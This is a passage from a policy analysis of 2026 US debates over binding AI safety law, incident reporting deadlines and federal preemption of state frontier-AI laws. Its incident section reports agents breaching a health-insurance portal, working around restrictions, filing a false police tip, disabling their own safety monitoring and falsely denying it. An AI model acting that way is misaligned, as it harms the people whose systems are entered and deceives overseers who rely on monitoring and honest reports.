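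He did not explain what the judges would do. He may have meant something like the Senate draft he was negotiating, which would reportedly let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. If so, his disagreement with Warner looks fairly small, because the Senate could have added a right of appeal to Warner's bill in a few sentences. A judge would not replace the board's other work, because someone has to examine a model before anyone can bring evidence about it to court. The 45 days of access would provide that evidence.

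Johnson gave a different reason for not legislating. He told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, Duball wrote. If so, Congress should keep technical details out of the statute, and one of the usual ways to do that is to have a board that can update its standards. Johnson's point therefore supports Warner's case more than his own.

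### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own bill, which it circulated among members of Congress in October, gave judges a much larger role. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model's release or use, but it would first have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to a Politico summary quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026).

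Merchant called the proposal "a bad joke". Many critics focused on the thresholds, as did Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, whose headline says the bill "only kicks in" at 50 deaths or $1 billion. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same numbers, and that bill also requires an imminent danger before the secretary of commerce can suspend a model. The main difference is that the House bill would let the secretary stop a model and then defend the decision, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until the government had made its case.

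| Arrangement | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Role of a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | The company | Its own judgment | None |
| Federal opt-in review | The company | Government findings, which it may ignore | None |
| Warner's bill | Unclear | Probably a violation of the board's standards | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Can review the order afterwards |
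| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size | Decides first |

In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) gave Anthropic some credit, arguing that a court-enforceable test is more useful than voluntary principles. He added that the outcome would depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", and that Anthropic had not published the full text.

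The word "imminent" is the biggest problem. Suppose government testers think there is a 5% chance that someone will use a model to make a deadly virus within the next year. Most people would want to delay that model, but a judge could easily find that the risk is not imminent. The July attack on Hugging Face would also have been a hard case, because the department would have had to prove that the same agents were about to do something far worse.

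Delay can also do more harm than a mistaken pause. A company whose safe model is wrongly stopped for two weeks loses two weeks of sales, but if a judge takes two weeks to stop a dangerous open-weight model, people may already have downloaded it, and no order can bring the copies back. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to 14 days, while both sides prepare their arguments. Congress could similarly let the department pause a model for two weeks on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would satisfy most of Cruz's objection without leaving a dangerous model available during the trial.

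Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They were right that, under the draft, the government would have to win in court before it could act. But no existing law lets the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a dangerous model.

### The incidents disclosed after mid-September

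More incidents came out during these debates. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most serious known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but considered its direct effects minor.

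On October 9 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought the impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

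OpenAI described two more cases on October 20, in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and one agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in a harmless way, but it had no satisfying explanation.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Time from event to notice |
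|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | 63 to 121 days |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July | Unclear | About two months after the event | About 60 days |
| Claude's other actions on real websites | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; public on October 9 | Unclear |
| OpenAI's other published cases | Mostly May and June | Unclear | Unclear; public by October 16 | Unclear |
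| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | Shortly before October 20 | Unclear | No outside victim reported | Not applicable |

Neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip looks like an imminent threat to American national security, so Warner's 30-day deadline would probably have applied. If the 30 days started with the incident, both companies missed the deadline by a wide margin. Even if the Medicare breach happened on June 30 and OpenAI told Australia on September 1, the notice came 33 days late. If the 30 days started when the company discovered the incident, as under the FRONTIER Act, it is impossible to say whether either company met the deadline, because the table doesn't include the detection dates.

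If Congress starts the reporting deadline at discovery, the rule is fairer, since companies cannot report what they do not know, but it also favors a company that rarely looks. Such a deadline works only if companies also have a duty to monitor. Warner's deadlines are also limited to reports to the federal government. A hospital or a foreign government whose systems an agent had entered might still wait months to be told unless the law also required companies to notify victims.

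Most of these cases happened in the spring and summer, months before the companies signed the Joint Commitment, and none shows that anyone broke it. They show that without the commitment, notice came too slowly under the self-regulation that Johnson defended in September.

### How much credit the companies deserve for disclosure

The companies can fairly reply that the public knows about most of these incidents only because they searched their own records and published what they found. Anthropic disclosed a spam message sent to a police tip line, which probably nobody would have traced, even though it was preparing to sell shares. A harsh response could lead other companies to search less carefully, because a company that never reads its logs has nothing to disclose and looks safer than one that reads them and reports what it finds.

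Aviation has combined voluntary and compulsory reporting for decades. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a NASA program in return for some protection from penalties, but airlines must report accidents to federal investigators immediately. The voluntary reports reveal small errors that no inspector would find, and the compulsory ones prevent anyone from hiding a crash. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

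Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to reveal. On the day of the White House lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity for months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI's own account of the attack had been fairly candid, but the emails contained information that outsiders could not have learned from the company's blog.

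Giving outside evaluators access would help more than another promise to be open. Under the plan that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in September, evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, and could see a problem without waiting for the company to announce it. Altman said that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. But while the access is voluntary, a company can end it, and is most likely to do so when evaluators have found something embarrassing.

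### The appeals of November 30

On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of the largest AI companies again asked for limits. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarized what each wanted.

In the second part of his September essay, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release, which went further than his company's October draft.

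The waiting period is his most interesting proposal, because it applies to the step that could make AI development accelerate out of control. If new models made researchers 20% faster, the wait would set development back by about 12 to 18 days of work per generation. The delays over five to eight generations could erase a 93-day lead over China unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

In a memo for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The idea is sensible, but it would be hard to write into law soon because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence on such a scale. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British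 prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

Microsoft, one of the country's largest companies, had not signed the Joint Commitment. Its policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, dated December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which Thune had wanted to keep optional. The companies still lacked a common plan. A month earlier, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) had compared the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

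Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Critics had asked for this kind of concrete delay in September. Six weeks is almost as long as the 45 days in Warner's bill, so this is the best evidence so far that a company can slow down on its own. But Amodei did not think it was enough. Axios had also reported shortly before Thanksgiving that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

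David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, replied for the skeptics by repeating his charge of "regulatory capture." He added that the fixed costs of Amodei's plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. He is right that it would make no sense to send evaluators to a company that has adapted a small model to sort its invoices. But thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would exempt such a company, and the waiting period would hardly affect a business that does not use its model to build a more powerful one. Safety advocates also worry about some smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which is a reason to set the thresholds carefully.

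No Republican in Congress appears to have answered the appeals by December 6. The administration's next step came on December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on their deadlines. The agreement behind those deadlines was still "nonbinding", according to Semafor, which Political Wire quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

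## Whether a federal law should override state AI laws

While Congress debated whether to impose binding rules on AI companies, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws on frontier AI. Many Republicans wanted any federal law to override these state laws, which is called *preemption*. Other Republicans defended the states' right to regulate, and several Democrats would accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules. Passing a safety bill therefore required settling this dispute as well as those over testing and rulemaking.

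### The attempts since 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, the kind that can pass the Senate without 60 votes. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Cruz championed it in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money, because provisions in such bills have to concern the budget. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with him, then changed her mind and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Tillis cast the only vote against removal. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

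*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Republicans were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the annual defense policy bill. Trump urged Congress to do that or pass a separate law, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. The final defense bill did not include the language.

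Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, arguing that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but without a federal statute on AI safety, it has to find a conflict with some other law or with the Constitution.

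Lawsuits can still pressure a state. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the suits were probably not the only reason.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Johnson and Scalise issued a statement of support with three committee chairmen: Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce, Jim Jordan of Judiciary and Brian Babin of Science, Space, and Technology. These five control most of a general AI bill's path through the House. But they endorsed the idea of a national standard before Republicans had agreed on what should be in it. A week later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described divisions in the party over children's online safety, copyright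 and data centers.

Johnson's support for the framework also seems somewhat at odds with what he said in September. If Congress overrode the state laws and left safety to the companies, the result would be much like the moratorium that the Senate removed.

### The state laws at stake

Three state laws deal directly with catastrophic risks from frontier models:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.
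- New York's RAISE Act (2025) requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois's law (2026) apparently requires outside audits. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said that her June draft with Obernolte would turn leading state auditing laws into a national standard, and neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this draft could preempt all three, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* expected the Illinois law to survive. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan's office also expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content, neither of which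 has much to do with AI agents hacking hospitals.

More state laws may follow. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported on a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, more often than the FRONTIER Act would require.

### What each proposal would override

The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) listed Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin among its Republican co-sponsors. In July the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call reported that this override would also last three years.

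A court could read the word "new" in two ways. If it means obligations passed after the federal act, California could keep its safety plan requirements, but Massachusetts could not add its evaluation requirements. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, existing state laws would also be at risk. ARI also worried that drafting problems could make a clause intended to be narrow apply more broadly.

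| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would leave to the states | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws regulating AI | Mainly laws that apply to everyone, not just to AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws on developing AI models | Laws on deploying and using AI | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state purchasing | Three years |
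| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Laws less protective than the federal one | Stricter laws | Unclear |
| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Child protection and product liability suits by attorneys general | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Child safety, civil rights, whistleblowers, liability under common law | Unclear |
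| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nobody reported a preemption clause in the Thune-Klobuchar bill, but Cruz probably wanted one. When he blocked Warner's safety-board bill on September 29, he said that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", Roll Call reported. Warner's bill may have needed more than the independent judges Cruz asked for to win his support. In September, Thune named the Democrats' two main objections to his own bill, and preemption was not one of them. Preemption was an obstacle to a Senate deal, but probably not the only one or the largest.

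Timing is a weakness of the July bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that its override would take effect immediately, while the federal audit market would "take years to set up". If courts read the bill as displacing California's law, the state's duty to publish a safety plan would lapse about a year before the federal one began, leaving a gap for the first of the three years. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

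### The case for one national standard

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a cyberattack or an engineered virus would cross state lines. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programs that a state emergency office would rarely see. These are good reasons for national rules, and some Democrats accept them. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that he supported the FRONTIER Act partly because it would set uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

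Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said at a House hearing he chaired in September 2025 that the country had to keep producing next-generation AI and that "we cannot do it with a patchwork of conflicting state laws". Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) quotes him and connects his complaint to his party's worry about losing the lead to China.

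The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few of them concern the safety of frontier models, so the estimate is weak evidence for overriding the ones that do.

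The China argument is weaker still when applied to the three frontier laws. None of them appears to make a company wait for a state's approval before releasing a model. Where they overlap, a company can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest. For most incidents, California requires a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines. If all 50 states required their own paperwork and each state's forms took two employees, a developer would need 100 more people. That would be a nuisance for a company that spends billions on AI, but it would not delay a model by weeks.

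The argument for overriding state laws would become much stronger if states began to block models. If a state banned a model and the developer could not tell which users lived there, as Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in June, the ban could effectively apply to the whole country. Congress could prevent that by allowing only the federal government to block models, while leaving states free to require reports and audits.

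### The Republicans who defend state power

Blackburn opposed the moratorium in 2025 mainly to protect children and musicians. Tennessee had passed a law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to block states from enforcing such protections before it had passed its own. Hawley thought states should be free to try different rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, had voted for the House budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said it was dangerous to restrict states for ten years when nobody knew what AI could do by then.

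Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 Republican governors in a letter asking Thune and Johnson to drop the moratorium. The governors saw it as an attack on protections their states had already passed. When the idea returned that November, Ron DeSantis of Florida called it a subsidy to Big Tech. He wanted states to keep the power to protect children from harmful apps and to deal with data centers that strain local power and water supplies.

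Most of these objections concern laws that the FRONTIER Act's clause would not override. Tennessee could still protect its singers, and Florida could still regulate data centers. Blackburn was also willing to override state laws on catastrophic risk, according to an outline of her AI bill from her Senate office. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026) reported that her March 2026 draft would still let state attorneys general enforce child protection measures and sue over defective AI systems. She and Cruz were therefore much closer on frontier safety than the fight over the moratorium suggests.

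Hawley's and Greene's arguments are harder to answer with a narrow clause. Congress has learned from the states' experiments. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the thresholds for harm in Anthropic's draft mirrored California's, and Trahan openly borrowed from state laws. If Congress had blocked these laws in 2025, it would have had less to draw on in 2026. Greene's point about uncertainty also favors a three-year override over a ten-year one.

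### What Democrats wanted in return

Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Trahan's July bill was one attempt to offer a standard strong enough to justify preemption, though Roll Call reported that its preemption clause made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. On November 19, after her party had won the midterms, Trahan changed her offer to *floor preemption*, under which the federal law would set a minimum, like the federal minimum wage, and stricter state laws would survive. The July version was closer to a ceiling, because states could not demand more than Congress did in the areas it covered.

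A federal floor would protect the Massachusetts proposal but leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. A state might require evaluations every four months but set lower fines than the federal law, and a court could reasonably call the state law either more or less protective.

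Anthropic endorsed almost the same condition as Cantwell and then circulated a draft that did not meet it. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement and replies that the draft set no such standard. Mowshowitz has the better argument, because the draft differs from the precedents Cimino cited, which were federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. A reactor needs a federal license and such a device normally needs federal approval before sale, whereas Anthropic's draft put the burden on the government.

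The company admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the clause was included because some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or federal level. He did not name them, but Cruz's demand fits the description.

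From January, Democrats can refuse to pass a federal law that bars stricter state rules, and Trump can veto one that allows them. The most plausible compromise looks like a strong federal law that overrides only the state duties it matches, and only once the federal duties are in force. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stay in place, so Republicans who reject every bill without preemption may end up with more of the patchwork of state laws they wanted to remove.
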